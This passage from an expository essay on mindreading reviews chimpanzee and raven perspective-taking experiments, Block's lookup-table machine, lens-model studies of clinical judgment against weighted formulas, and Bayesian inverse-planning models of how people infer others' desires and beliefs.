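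This pattern lets the interpreter learn from less data. If the firm discovers that people who write "I need to switch off" usually want their evenings free, the interpreter adds one link from the phrase to the variable, and all 50 answers adjust. The scorer has to learn 50 new weights, and each requires data on past candidates who used the phrase and whose answer to that question the firm knows. If the firm adds a question, the interpreter again needs one new link, while the scorer needs 1,000 new weights. A variable like this can take its value from the log-odds sum described earlier, so a system can use one and still add up cues.

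Povinelli and others tested for this kind of transfer in a 1990 experiment, which Heyes recounts. One trainer, the Knower, was in the room while somebody put food under one of four cups, and another, the Guesser, came in afterwards. Each then pointed at a cup. Two chimpanzees learned to choose the Knower's cup more often than the Guesser's. The experimenters then had both trainers present during the hiding, with a bag over the Guesser's head. An animal that had been tracking who saw the food should have chosen correctly at once. The chimpanzees favoured the Knower over the full 30 trials, but their first five choices were at chance. They had probably learned one association with the trainer's presence and then a separate one with the bag.

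### When a shared variable is about a mind

Immediate success with a new cue also would not prove that an animal uses a variable for knowing, as Heyes shows with an imaginary chimpanzee called Arthur. Arthur has learned to hold back from food when a dominant rival hid it or watched another animal hide it. One day he sees the rival watching a third animal that keeps glancing at a hiding place, and he holds back again, though he has never lost food after such a scene. Whiten would count this as evidence of such a variable. But the glancing scene may look to Arthur like the hiding scenes. Or he may have noticed that animals often glance at places where they hide things, so that glancing reminds him of hiding. Conditioning experiments show that rats form such indirect associations.

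*Snipping or Editing?* (Andrews, 2016) describes and criticises a statistical test suggested by the philosopher Elliott Sober. Both sides of the debate had appealed to parsimony. Defenders of mindreading said that one mental state explains results that otherwise need many rules, while Povinelli and Vonk said that beliefs about behaviour are enough without beliefs about minds. Sober derived a prediction about two earlier tasks, in which chimpanzees preferred to steal food through an opaque tunnel rather than a transparent one, and through a quiet trapdoor rather than a noisy one. Being seen and being heard have little in common superficially. If a chimpanzee avoids both because the competitor would notice, then passing one task should make it more likely to pass the other soon afterwards, even among animals facing the same tunnels and doors. If it has two separate habits, success on one task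 should not help predict success on the other.

A correlation might also appear because some animals are hungrier or more attentive than others. Andrews raises a different objection, that a chimpanzee that knows nothing of minds could still connect the tasks through the idea of detection. Litmus paper detects acid without having a mind, and a chimpanzee might likewise treat its rivals as things that detect whatever is loud or in plain view. Sober's test could therefore reveal a shared variable without showing that the variable is about a mind. Povinelli and Vonk had already allowed for this. They accept that chimpanzees have intervening variables, since chimpanzees group pursed lips and bristling hair under something like "threat display" and predict a charge from it. But they doubt whether any of these variables represents an experience such as seeing.

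Derek Penn and Povinelli conceded somewhat more in 2007, in a passage that Andrews quotes. They would count an animal as using a variable for a mental state if it could treat different-looking behaviours as equivalent because the same cognitive state produced them. They denied that any experiment had shown this. Clatterbuck, in a chapter on causal models of mindreading, finds that statistical comparison of models helps to explain the advantages of intervening variables but provides no way to test for them. Andrews concludes that the dispute rests on an artificial separation, since in some cases knowing the regularities in behaviour is knowing about mental states.

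Buckner, in *The Semantic Problem(s) with Research on Animal Mind-Reading*, argues that the logical problem threatens every concept, including ordinary human ones. We recognise cows by their shape, their mooing and the smell of manure. A sceptic could say that we have no concept of a cow, only one of cowish looks, sounds and smells, and could fool us with a horse in a costume and a hidden loudspeaker. Building on the philosopher Fred Dretske, Buckner replies that a representation can be about cows, rather than the signs of cows, if a person who discovers such mistakes changes which signs they use so as to track cows better. On this view, if a chimpanzee takes up new cues because they indicate what others see, and combines them with the old ones in new situations, its variable is about seeing. The chimpanzee doesn't have to master every cue or avoid all mistakes.

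Buckner adds that a subordinate has no reason to care about the direction of a dominant's eyes except as a sign of what the dominant sees, because the dominant's seeing is what leads to a beating. This reply won't work against Povinelli's separate suggestion that chimpanzees choosing stone tools respond to the effort of lifting them rather than to their weight, because effort matters to a chimpanzee in its own right.

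Buckner's standard is about how a reader learns rather than what it responds to now, so it can also be applied to readers of text. If candidates start using chatbots to write their refusals, a reader who tracks what the candidates want should come to rely less on their wording and more on other evidence, such as the questions they asked earlier. A reader who tracks only wording has no reason to make that particular change.

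### The goggles test

In 1998, Heyes proposed an experiment that uses a cue the animal has not had a chance to link to other people's behaviour. In Povinelli and Vonk's version, a chimpanzee plays with a red bucket and a blue one. She can see through the blue bucket when it is over her head, but not through the red one. She then meets two people, each wearing one of the buckets, and can beg for food from either. Povinelli and Vonk wrote that if she chose the person in the blue bucket, we could be highly confident that she represented that person as seeing her.

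The cue has to be new so that the chimpanzee has never seen people wear red buckets. She could learn a direct link between the buckets and what their wearers do only by watching them, so a list of such links has no entry for red buckets yet. She has learned that the red bucket stops her from seeing, and she may know from other occasions that people who can't see her don't respond to begging. Only something that covers both her own case and other people's can connect these two facts. Povinelli and Vonk also require the cue to be arbitrary, like a colour, so that it doesn't resemble anything the animal already has a rule about. This rules out the resemblance explanation of Arthur's behaviour. An ordinary blindfold would fail the test, since the animal may have watched blindfolded people behave oddly.

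In *The goggles experiment*, Karg, Schmelz and colleagues (2015) ran two experiments with this design at a sanctuary in Uganda. In one, 25 chimpanzees spent eight minutes finding out whether a face mask was opaque or see-through. An experimenter then held a similar mask in front of her face and turned towards one of two cameras. The chimpanzees looked at the same camera in about 60 percent of trials and at the other in about 33 percent, whichever kind of mask they had experienced. In an earlier, similar study with blindfolds, 18-month-old infants followed the adult's gaze more if they had been able to see through the blindfold themselves. Karg and colleagues suggest that chimpanzees follow gaze too automatically for the test to work.

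In the other experiment, eighteen chimpanzees competed with an experimenter by trying to steal food from one of two boxes, one with an opaque lid and one with a lid made of fly screen. While the lids were raised, the chimpanzees could see a peanut through the screen. Once the lids were closed, both looked opaque from the chimpanzee's side, but the experimenter opposite could still see through the screen, and she pulled the food away if she saw a hand. The chimpanzees reached into the opaque box about 56 percent of the time, or between one and two more times in 24 than expected by chance. They did about as well when the other lid was obviously transparent, and had no preference when the experimenter had left the room. Choosing the opaque box earned them food, so they could have learned to prefer it during the test, but they didn't improve over the trials.

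In training, when the same animals only had to notice which box the experimenter faced, they had been right at least 10 times out of 12 in two consecutive sessions. They followed the visible cue much more reliably than whatever they carried over from their own experience. The small preference is also hard to interpret for individual animals, because six of the eighteen were above chance with both the screen and the transparent lid, and eight were above chance in only one of those conditions.

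Kano, Krupenye and colleagues (2019), in *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action*, applied the method to false beliefs. They showed 47 chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans a cloth barrier that was opaque for some and see-through at close range for the others. The two kinds looked the same from a distance. The apes then watched a film in which an ape-like character hid an object in one of two boxes while a man looked on. While the man was behind the barrier, the character moved the object to the other box and then took it away. When the man came back, he reached between the boxes for six seconds.

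Apes that had experienced the barrier as opaque looked longer at the box where the man had last seen the object, as if expecting him to search there, while those that had seen through it showed no preference. The difference between the groups was statistically significant, but it comes from the 30 apes that looked at either box during the reach. The groups did not differ in which box they looked at first. Kano and colleagues note that attempts to repeat this version of the false-belief test with human participants have mostly failed, though their own result matches an earlier one with apes.

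Results in other species are mixed. In *Ravens attribute visual access to unseen competitors*, Bugnyar, Reber and Buckner (2016) let ravens learn to use a peephole, then played them the sounds of another raven next door. The ravens hid their food as if they were being watched when the peephole was open, but not when it was closed. No other bird was there, so they could not have been following its gaze. *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers* reports a negative result.

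Some philosophers doubt that even a clear success would show mindreading. Lurz suggests that a chimpanzee could learn that a barrier blocks the straight line between its eyes and an object, then apply a rule about such lines to others. Andrews suggests that the animal may notice only that it can't do things while wearing a certain colour. Heyes replies that nobody has independent evidence that animals think in these ways, and that a rival explanation counts for little without it. In both Lurz's and Andrews's proposals, the animal also learns about a property from its own experience, applies it to others and connects it with behaviour it has never seen paired with the cue. Both philosophers therefore still rely on a shared variable, though they question whether it should be called "seeing".

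*Submentalizing or Mentalizing in a Level 1 Perspective-Taking Task* describes a stricter test for people. It uses two telescopes with transparent lenses, one of which makes a particular object invisible, so someone following a rule about transparent barriers would treat both the same. People count the dots on a screen more slowly when a human figure in the picture faces only some of them. This looks like automatic mindreading, but Heyes reports that an arrow slows them just as much. So even people who can think about what others see may respond directly to a cue.

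### Right answers with no shared structure

The philosopher Ned Block described an extreme case of direct links in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He imagined a machine that holds an hour-long typed conversation with a judge. Its programmers have listed every sensible conversation of that length in advance. Whenever the judge types something, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with everything typed so far and prints the next line. Its replies would be as sensible as the programmers' own, but Block thought the machine had no more intelligence than a toaster.

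Such a table could contain an excellent imitation of the candidate. It would have one reply that mentions her evenings and another that turns down a Thursday dinner, but nothing in the machine would connect the two. If the programmers decided that she no longer minded working late, they would have to find and rewrite every affected conversation, whereas the interpreter would need a change to only one variable.

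Block's example shows that no number of correct answers logically guarantees shared structure. The example is less relevant to systems that somebody could build. If the judge has only ten sensible things to say at each of 50 turns, the machine must be ready for 10⁵⁰ conversations, roughly the number of atoms in the Earth. A system of ordinary size that handles conversations nobody listed must be reusing something from one to the next. It could be reusing grammar or common topics rather than beliefs and desires, so we can't tell from good conversation alone what the shared parts represent. Researchers who looked inside language models have found some hidden variables about people.

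### What a single variable leaves out

Sharing a variable also has a drawback, which personality researchers have measured. Psychologists often reduce a long questionnaire to scores on the Big Five personality traits (extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and openness), then use those scores to predict things such as health or income. Each score works like an intervening variable between the answers to individual questions and the predictions.

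Seeboth and Mõttus (2018), in *Successful Explanations Start with Accurate Descriptions*, used data on 8,719 people from a long-running British study to predict 40 outcomes, either from the Big Five personality traits or directly from the 50 questionnaire items used to measure them. They fitted each formula on one part of the sample and tested it on another, so that a formula could not do well just by fitting chance patterns. On average, the items explained about 30 percent more of the variation in outcomes than the Big Five did. Removing the part of each item that reflected the Big Five reduced the items' predictive power only slightly.

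One item can predict an outcome better than a total that includes it. Suppose that ten items measure sociability and each pair correlates at 0.3, and that how often people go dancing correlates at 0.3 with "I enjoy parties" and is related to the other nine items only through that one. Its correlation with each of the others is then 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.09. Its correlation with the ten-item total is (0.3 + 9 × 0.09) ÷ √37, or about 0.18, where 37 is the variance of the total. The single item explains 9 percent of the variation in dancing and the total explains about 3 percent, so adding the other nine answers makes the prediction worse.

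Replacing a list of cues with a shared hidden variable loses information if the cues still help predict the answer once the variable's value is known. Personality questionnaire items evidently do, and the information they add isn't just noise. *Personality Traits Below Facets* (Mõttus, Kandler and colleagues, 2017) examined what remained of 240 items after the broader traits were removed. For most items, different observers still agreed about the person to some extent, and the remaining differences between people were fairly stable over time and partly heritable.

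These results are evidence against summarising a person with five numbers, but much weaker evidence against hidden variables in general. "Wants her evenings free" is far narrower than extraversion, and a good model of somebody's mind would contain many beliefs and wishes that specific. Predicting from individual items also requires plenty of data, because linking 50 items to 40 outcomes takes 2,000 weights, whereas assigning each item to one of five traits and linking the traits to the outcomes takes 250. With a few hundred people instead of several thousand, the trait scores might well predict better. A reader with enough past cases can also combine the two, using the variable for most questions and linking a cue directly to an outcome wherever that improves the prediction.

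## What formulas that reproduce human judgment show about human understanding

Psychologists cannot directly observe whether a clinician uses a hidden variable to get from the cues to a verdict, but they can record the cues and verdicts and look for a formula that connects them. Such a formula predicts the clinician's judgments, whereas the formulas in the studies that Meehl collected predicted outcomes such as success on parole. From the 1950s onwards, researchers found that a weighted sum of the cues often predicts these judgments well, which looked like evidence that experts who believe they are interpreting a person are really adding up scores.

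### The lens model and its equation

The framework for this research is the psychologist Egon Brunswik's lens model, in which cues link a hidden attribute to a person's judgment of it. Each cue has some statistical relation to the attribute and some influence on the judgment, and the judge is accurate to the extent that these match across the cues.

Suppose that the manager reads 200 refusals and rates how willing each candidate is to reconsider, and that the firm later finds out how willing they were. A researcher codes the same cues in every message and fits two weighted sums, one to the candidates' actual willingness and one to the manager's ratings. An equation that the psychologist Ledyard Tucker published in 1964 connects the two:

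achievement = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

All the terms are correlations.

- Achievement is the correlation between the manager's ratings and the truth.
- Rₑ is the correlation between the truth and the weighted sum that best predicts it. It is low if the messages contain little information, or if no simple sum can extract it.
- Rₛ is the correlation between the manager's ratings and the weighted sum that best predicts them. It falls if the manager is inconsistent, or combines cues in some way other than adding them.
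- G is the correlation between the predictions of the two sums. It is high if the manager weights the cues much as they deserve.
- C is the correlation between what the two sums leave unexplained. It is above zero if the manager picks up something real that the sums miss, such as a telling combination of cues or a cue that the researcher didn't code.

The personality psychologist David Funder described what has to happen before a judge can weigh any cues. Under his Realistic Accuracy Model (1995), a judge gets a trait right only if the person does something relevant to it and the judge can observe this, notices it, and uses it correctly. The candidate's wish for free evenings has to lead her to do something, such as asking about the hours, and she has to ask the manager, not just a friend. The manager has to notice the question and connect it with evenings rather than, say, overtime pay.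 Funder treated accuracy as the product of these steps, so a complete failure at any of them brings it to zero. The model doesn't specify how the judge carries out the last step, which could be by adding up cues or by imagining the candidate's life.

### Weighted sums that match the judge

Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, fitted weighted sums to the ratings of individual judges. Two of them rated the intelligence of 100 people, each described by nine numbers. The best weighted sum for each judge correlated at .948 with the first judge's ratings and at .829 with the second's. When the first judge rated the same people again several days later, the two sets of ratings correlated at only .876, so the formula matched the judge's ratings more closely than the judge's own second attempt did. For the second judge, Hoffman found that the sum did not account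 for about 18 percent of the variation, even after allowing for the judge's inconsistency.

Hoffman also asked the judges to divide 100 points among the nine numbers according to how much each mattered to them. The second judge's points agreed well with the fitted weights. The first judge's agreed less well, although the formula reproduced that judge's ratings almost perfectly.

Another of Hoffman's examples was Psychologist D, a counselling psychologist who rated people's sociability from eight scores on a personality questionnaire. D said that the scores for liking change and for affiliation counted only as a pair, and only if both were quite high or quite low, and that extreme scores mattered much more than middling ones. Hoffman reported a formula based on this description, with two pairs of scores multiplied together and all the terms adjusted to emphasise extremes. It correlated at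 .88 with D's ratings, while an ordinary weighted sum of the eight scores correlated at .91. Hoffman suggested that people may like to think of themselves as more complex than they are, but called such generalisations reckless with a sample of one. The comparison also tested only one translation of D's account into algebra. D had talked about needing "at least two or three scales" above a certain level, a rule about counting and thresholds that multiplication captures only roughly.

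A larger study, Goldberg's *Man versus Model of Man* (1970), tested whether such a formula could replace the person it came from. It used ratings that Meehl had gathered from 29 clinical psychologists, who judged how likely each of 861 psychiatric patients was to have a psychosis rather than a neurosis, the period's term for milder disorders. They based each rating on the patient's 11 scale scores from a long questionnaire, the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory. Meehl had chosen the task because clinicians believed that the pattern of scores mattered more than any single one.

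Goldberg fitted a weighted sum to each clinician's ratings without using the patients' diagnoses, then compared the ratings and the formulas' predictions with the diagnoses. The clinicians' ratings correlated with the diagnoses at .28 on average, and the formulas' predictions at .31. For 25 of the 29 clinicians, the formula did better. When Goldberg built each formula from about a seventh of the patients and tested it on the rest, it still beat the clinician 79 percent of the time.

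The lens model equation explains how a formula that reproduces a clinician's judgments can be more accurate than the clinician. For the average clinician, G was .68, Rₑ was .46, Rₛ was .77 and C was .08. The first term of the equation is 0.68 × 0.46 × 0.77, or about .24, and the second is about .05. A formula applies the same weights every time, so its Rₛ is 1, which raises the first term to .31. The second term falls to zero, because the formula omits whatever the clinician was doing besides adding. The gain of .07 from consistency is larger than the loss of .05. Goldberg blamed the clinicians' inconsistency on boredom, fatigue, illness and other distractions.

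Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, found the same pattern across 78 papers covering 259 tasks and almost 320,000 judgments, on subjects as varied as the weather and children's reading. Average achievement was .55, and they estimated that weighted sums fitted to the judges would have reached .64. The average Rₛ was .80, so the sums left more than a third of the variation in people's judgments unexplained. Some of that unexplained variation is noise. Hoffman's .948 was an unusually close fit by comparison.

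### Why a close fit doesn't identify the process

Hoffman was careful not to claim that the judges were computing weighted sums. Suppose a judge's ratings always equal X + Y, where X and Y are two positive scores. They also always equal √(X² + Y² + 2XY), so no set of ratings could show whether the judge added the scores or used squares, products and a square root. Hoffman took a term for this from mineralogy. Calcite and aragonite have different crystal structures, but a chemist who reports only their composition can't distinguish them, because both are calcium carbonate. Mineralogists call calcite that has formed from aragonite a paramorph of it. Similarly, a paramorphic representation of a judge reproduces the ratings but may not describe how the judge reached them.

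Two formulas can be hard to tell apart even if they aren't equivalent. X + 2Y and 2X + Y weight the cues in opposite ways, yet they correlate at .80 if X and Y are unrelated, and at .93 if X and Y correlate at .5. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Dawes reported a test that takes advantage of this. Dawes and Bernard Corrigan had made 10,000 formulas for each of five tasks, with random weights but correct signs, so that every cue pushed the prediction in the right direction. The table gives average correlations with the true answers.

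| Task | Judges | Formulas fitted to the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's data) | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 |
| Grades of Illinois students, judged by Illinois students | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 |
| The same grades, judged by Oregon students | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 |
| Later faculty ratings of Oregon students | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 |
| Values assigned to ellipses | .84 | .89 | .84 | .97 |

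On the whole, the random formulas did about as well as the formulas fitted to the judges, and equal weights did better than both. This weakens the idea that a formula fitted to an expert captures that expert's particular knowledge. Knowing whether each cue should raise or lower the prediction seems to be enough for most of the formula's success.

In the ellipse task, the experimenters set the true values by multiplying size by eccentricity, eccentricity by greyness and size by greyness, then adding the three products. An increase in size therefore raised the value more for a dark, elongated ellipse than for a pale, round one. Even so, adding the three measurements with equal weights gave answers that correlated at .97 with the true values. If a person had judged the ellipses by the experimenters' rule, a psychologist using regression might have concluded that the person was just adding the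 measurements.

A weighted sum can imitate this rule because a larger size always means a higher value, whatever the other two measurements are. Sums fit well when every cue keeps the same direction, as size does here. In the kitchen example, an opened drawer indicates opposite things depending on what the woman believes, so a judge who reasoned perfectly about what she wants would have an Rₛ of zero. Psychological tests are the opposite case, because their makers try to build scales on which a higher score means more of something. A sum's good fit to judgments based on test scores therefore reflects the design of the tests as well as the judge's thinking.

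A weighted sum can also fit a judge who works through a series of questions instead of adding up cues. Suppose the manager decides that a candidate wants her evenings free if she asked about the hours, and checks for a mention of children only if she didn't. If each cue appears independently in half of the messages, the best weighted sum correlates at .82 with the manager's verdicts, slightly above the average Rₛ in Karelaia and Hogarth's collection.

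Researchers can look for such steps by asking judges to think aloud and turning the transcripts into a sequence of rules, a method called process tracing. *Linear Regression and Process-Tracing Models of Judgment* (Einhorn, Kleinmuntz and Kleinmuntz, 1979) argues that this method and regression are complementary. Regression shows how cues trade off against one another over many cases, while a transcript shows what the judge attends to and in what order. On this view, finding that a weighted sum fits someone's judgments does not refute that person's account of asking a series of questions. But Psychologist D's case suggests that people can misdescribe how they judge, so transcripts can be inaccurate. Neither method is decisive alone, though rules drawn from a transcript become more credible if they predict judgments on new cases that a weighted sum gets wrong.

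### Who finds the cues

The judges in these studies saw very little of the people they judged. Hoffman required the same set of cues for every person, each a number or a category, and ruled out ambiguous ones. Hoffman argued that without such control, nobody could work out how the judge combined the information. But this meant the researchers had taken over most of Funder's steps. They had chosen relevant cues, made them available, and printed them where the judge could hardly miss them.

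Dawes thought that people are good at knowing what to look for and how to code it, but bad at putting the pieces together. He describes a 1972 study by Hillel Einhorn in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, which was then fatal. The doctors coded features of each biopsy and then rated the overall severity of the disease. Their ratings had practically no relation to how long the patients lived, but a formula using the features the same doctors had coded did predict survival. Dawes compares this to chess, where a grandmaster considers no more moves than a lesser expert but knows which ones to consider.

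If the interpreter writes down "wants her evenings free: 8 out of 10", a weighted sum of this and other numbers may predict the final judgment very well. But the formula would describe what happened after the interpreter had inferred a desire. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993), in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, ask whether an overall impression of a person should count as an input to a formula or as an act of combination, and concede that the boundary between coding and combining isn't always clear.

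Karelaia and Hogarth compared tasks in which researchers supplied the cues with tasks in which judges had to work out the values, and often find the cues, themselves. Among tasks with more than three cues, achievement averaged .46 when researchers supplied the cues and .62 when they didn't. Across all the tasks, C was .03 when researchers supplied the cues and .13 when they didn't, which suggests that judges in the second group used information the researchers hadn't recorded. The tasks and judges also differed, so the way the cues were presented may not explain the whole difference. Many of the experimental papers gave no value for C, and Karelaia and Hogarth entered zero for them. They want more research like that of Samuel Gosling and colleagues, in which strangers judge somebody's personality from an office or a bedroom.

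They also criticise the lens model equation. Brunswik stressed that people substitute one cue for another, relying, for example, on a question about the hours in one message and a remark about children in the next. A single set of weights fitted to all of a person's judgments averages over these substitutions.

### What the weighted sums missed

The 29 clinicians' ratings contained more than a weighted sum and noise. When Goldberg averaged all their ratings of each patient, the average correlated at .35 with the diagnosis, while a weighted sum fitted to the average reached only .33. Averaging cancels individuals' random errors, so the formula's gain from consistency shrank to about .04, less than the roughly .05 it lost by leaving out everything except the sum. The difference is tiny, but it means that the clinicians shared some valid way of reading the scores that a weighted sum does not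 reproduce. Dawes and colleagues nevertheless call it a consistent finding that only the part of a judgment that a sum can predict is related to the truth.

Yoav Ganzach returned to the same ratings decades later and identified some of what was missing. *Nonlinear models of clinical judgment* (1995) attributes the failure of earlier searches to a lack of good nonlinear formulas, and reports that formulas fit better when they include scatter, the spread among a patient's scores. If one patient has two moderate scores and another has one high and one low score with the same average, an equally weighted sum treats them alike. *Theory and Configurality in Clinical Judgments of Expert and Novice Psychologists* (Ganzach, 1997) reports that 25 of the 29 clinicians reliably gave higher ratings of psychosis to patients with more scatter, as if the worst scores counted extra. The other four were all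 trainees, and the tendency was stronger among the staff psychologists than among the trainees, though the two groups were equally accurate.

Adding scatter to the formulas raised the share of variation they explained by only about one percentage point, from roughly 58 percent. A psychologist who looked only at fit would have seen almost no reason to include scatter. Nearly every judge can therefore show a pattern that barely affects the fit of a weighted sum.

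The pattern also contained some truth. Ganzach (1998), in *Nonlinear Models in Decision Making*, measured scatter separately for the psychosis scales and the neurosis scales. Adding both measures to the best existing formula for the diagnosis raised its correlation with the diagnoses of new patients from .44 to .46 in one set of records, and from .41 to .45 in another. Ganzach's explanation is that a single strong psychotic symptom, such as mania, was enough for a diagnosis of psychosis at the time, so a patient's highest psychotic score deserved more weight than the rest. Goldberg had earlier checked 65 nonlinear rules that clinicians commonly used with the questionnaire, and found no more support for them than chance would produce. The clinicians seem to have picked up a useful regularity that their official rules didn't express.

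They could have done this without modelling minds, just by knowing how hospitals assign diagnoses. Once Ganzach wrote that regularity as an extra term, it was one more way of aggregating cues. A nonlinear remainder is therefore no better evidence of insight into minds than a good linear fit is of mere aggregation.

### The broken leg

Meehl's formula for predicting whether a professor will go to the cinema fails when the family doctor reports that he has just broken his leg. Someone could add broken legs to the formula and weight them correctly, given enough records of injured professors. But countless other facts like this are too rare for anyone to have collected the records. The doctor can make the prediction without records by knowing what legs are for, and can also tell that the injury won't matter if the hospital is showing the film on the professor's ward. This requires a causal model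 of how people get to films, but hardly a model of a mind. A comparable case that involves belief is a professor who has heard, wrongly, that the cinema has closed. A friend could predict that he will stay at home by attributing a false belief to him, or by using the general rule that people don't go to places they have been told are closed.

Formulas fitted to ordinary cases reveal little about a judge's ability to recognise a rare but decisive fact. Suppose that a judge follows a weighted sum in 199 cases out of 200, and in the last one notices something decisive and moves the rating by two standard deviations. The sum will still explain about 98 percent of the variation in the judge's ratings. Testing whether the judge can recognise a decisive fact, such as a broken leg, requires including a case that contains one.

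Besides recognising real broken legs, the judge must leave the formula alone the rest of the time, and people are bad at that. Dawes and colleagues describe an experiment in which people guessed which of two baseball players had won an award. The researchers told them, correctly, that the player whose team finished higher had won 70 percent of the time. People who knew a lot about baseball did worse than people who knew little, apparently because they set this rule aside more often. Both groups would have done better if they had always picked the player whose team finished higher.

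Dawes ran a similar test on colleagues who selected graduate students at the University of Oregon. He secretly gave them some applicants who had fallen below a cut-off based on grades and test scores but seemed to have some special strength. The colleagues believed that every applicant had passed the cut-off, and none of them noticed the additions. None rated any of the added applicants highly enough to have a chance of admission. For every applicant below the cut-off with a particular strength, there was one above it with a comparable strength.

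Dawes and colleagues cite two studies from 1989 in which doctors who had examined the patients made better predictions than a formula did. The doctors may have seen signs that the formula didn't include, as Meehl's example would suggest. But a later version of one of the scoring systems predicted which intensive-care patients would survive better than doctors did. Overriding a formula evidently improves predictions when the judge has information that the formula lacks, and does so much less often when the judge merely feels that the case is special.

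### Predicting people without attributing beliefs

The comparison between formulas and people has so far rested on the assumption that people predict one another as the interpreter does, which the philosopher Kristin Andrews disputes. Her book *Do Apes Read Minds?* (2012) argues for pluralism about folk psychology, the everyday practice of understanding and anticipating other people. Philosophers had mostly described this practice as attributing beliefs and desires and working out what they would lead someone to do. According to Andrews, people often predict others without doing this. They expect a colleague to be late because she always is, a waiter to bring the menu because waiters do, and a friend to lend them money because he is generous. They also rely on stereotypes about age, sex or occupation, and on what they would do themselves. Attributing beliefs and desires is one method among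 several, and Andrews thinks it matters most when someone does something surprising and others want an explanation.

If Andrews is right, a weighted sum may sometimes come closer to the process people actually use than Hoffman's caution suggests. Someone who predicts behaviour from habits and stereotypes uses regularities that a formula can contain. Traits are harder to classify. Calling a friend generous summarises many past acts and predicts new ones, so generosity serves as a hidden variable. Generosity is also part of a model of a mind, as that term is usually used in this debate, yet a person can use it without any idea of what the friend believes.

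Ordinary cases seldom show whether somebody is predicting a person's actions from her habits or from her beliefs, because both usually lead to the same prediction. A woman who takes the 8:10 train every morning also believes it will run. Suppose the railway cancels it one day. If she hasn't heard, someone using either method will expect her on the platform. If she read the notice the night before, only someone going by her habit will still expect her there.

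## Experiments that compare cue-based and goal-based models of social judgment

When a train is cancelled, a commuter's habits and beliefs lead to different predictions about what they will do. Psychologists have built large sets of animated scenes in which rival accounts of social judgment also make different predictions. They ask people what the figures in a scene want or believe, then compare the answers with those of two kinds of computer model. A cue-based model judges directly from visible features, such as movement towards an object. A goal-based model uses inverse planning to work back from an action to the beliefs and desires behind it.

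### Inferring a preference from a walk

The best-known example is in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017). A student leaves his office to buy lunch from a Korean, a Lebanese or a Mexican food truck. The campus has two parking spots, so at most two trucks can come on any day. From the door he can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far spot. He walks past the Korean truck and round the building, sees the Lebanese truck, and goes back to the Korean one.

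People who watch this tend to judge that he likes Mexican food best, then Korean, then Lebanese, and that he had expected to find the Mexican truck in the far spot. There is no Mexican truck in the scene, so they can't have reached these judgments by noting which truck he walked towards.

Inverse planning starts with a model that runs forwards, from a mind to a walk. In the model of Baker and colleagues, the student sees whatever is in his line of sight and uses it to update what he already believed. He then heads for the meal that seems most worth the walk. Every step has a small cost, and he occasionally picks a worse option. The observer runs this model for many combinations of beliefs and desires, and applies Bayes' rule, which takes this form when there are more than two possibilities:

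probability of a state of mind after the walk ∝ probability of the walk given that state of mind × probability of that state of mind before the walk

In a simplified version of the calculation, the student can rank the three trucks in six ways, and he feels sure of one of three things about the far spot, namely that it holds the Lebanese truck, that it holds the Mexican truck or that it is empty. That makes 18 combinations of ranking and belief, all equally likely at the start. He decides whether to pass the Korean truck and then whether to go back to it, and each time he does what suits his beliefs and desires with probability 0.9.

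Passing the Korean truck makes sense only if he expects to find one he likes better. Going back makes sense only if he prefers Korean food to Lebanese, since he has now seen the Lebanese truck. Both decisions make sense only if he ranks the trucks Mexican, Korean, Lebanese and expects to find the Mexican one. Under that combination of ranking and expectation, the walk has a probability of 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. Thirteen other combinations require one mistake, and the walk has a probability of 0.09 under each. The remaining four require two mistakes, and the probability under each is 0.01. These figures add up to 2.02, so the probability of the first combination rises from about 6 percent to 0.81 ÷ 2.02, or 40 percent. None of the others exceeds 5 percent.

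If the far spot had been empty, the student would have gone back whether he wanted Mexican or Lebanese food, so his walk would no longer have shown which he wanted. In the experiment, both the full model and the human observers stopped distinguishing between the two desires when the spot was empty.

### Planning against motion cues

Baker and colleagues asked 16 people to rate the student's desires and initial beliefs in 73 scenes like this one. For comparison, they built a weighted sum of motion cues. It had ten weights, which covered the student's movement towards the truck in question, movement towards an alternative, and a starting value for each rating.

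In a second experiment, 176 people saw only the student's path and had to work out where three food carts were. They knew that he preferred Afghan food to Burmese and Burmese to Colombian, and that the Afghan and Burmese carts might be closed. In one scene, he looks at the north spot, walks on until he can see the west spot, then returns to the north. Most people concluded that the Burmese cart was in the north and that the Afghan cart was in the west but closed.

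The table gives each model's correlation with people's average judgments. The researchers fitted every model on some of the scenes and tested it on the rest. They also tested two reduced planning models, one in which the student's beliefs are always true and one in which walking carries no penalty.

| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Locations of the carts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse planning | .91 | .78 | .91 |
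| Motion cues | .62 | .77 | .61 |
| Planning with only true beliefs | .72 | −.02 | .63 |
| Planning with free walking | .75 | .10 | .46 |

The motion-cue model predicted people's belief ratings nearly as well as inverse planning did. Its predictions mostly fell into two clusters with little variation within each, so it was mainly separating two broad groups of scenes. The planning model's correlation of .91 with people's desire ratings has a similar weakness. The scenes belonged to seven types, such as going straight to the near truck or checking the far spot and coming back. Within a type, the model's predictions were almost unrelated to people's desire ratings, so the high correlation shows that the model ranked the seven types correctly. The planning model was somewhat better at tracking small differences in people's belief ratings.

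Baker and colleagues also left out five scenes in which no rational plan could explain the student's path. A planning model would probably do worst on these scenes, and people can presumably still form some opinion about a student who wanders.

The change of task between the experiments is better evidence for inverse planning than any single correlation. The cue model needed 48 new weights for the carts, and its accuracy depended heavily on which scenes the researchers used to fit them, with a 95 percent interval from .10 to .83. The planning model kept the same account of seeing, believing and walking, and the researchers refitted only one number, which controls how reliably the student picks the best option.

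The reduced models show that attributing goals to someone isn't enough to predict how people judge that person's beliefs. With the wrong assumptions about beliefs or effort, a planning model predicted these judgments far worse than two motion cues did. The model that didn't allow for false beliefs was also worse at predicting people's judgments of desires, because a detour to an empty spot or a disliked truck makes little sense if the student knew what was there.

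### Helping and hindering

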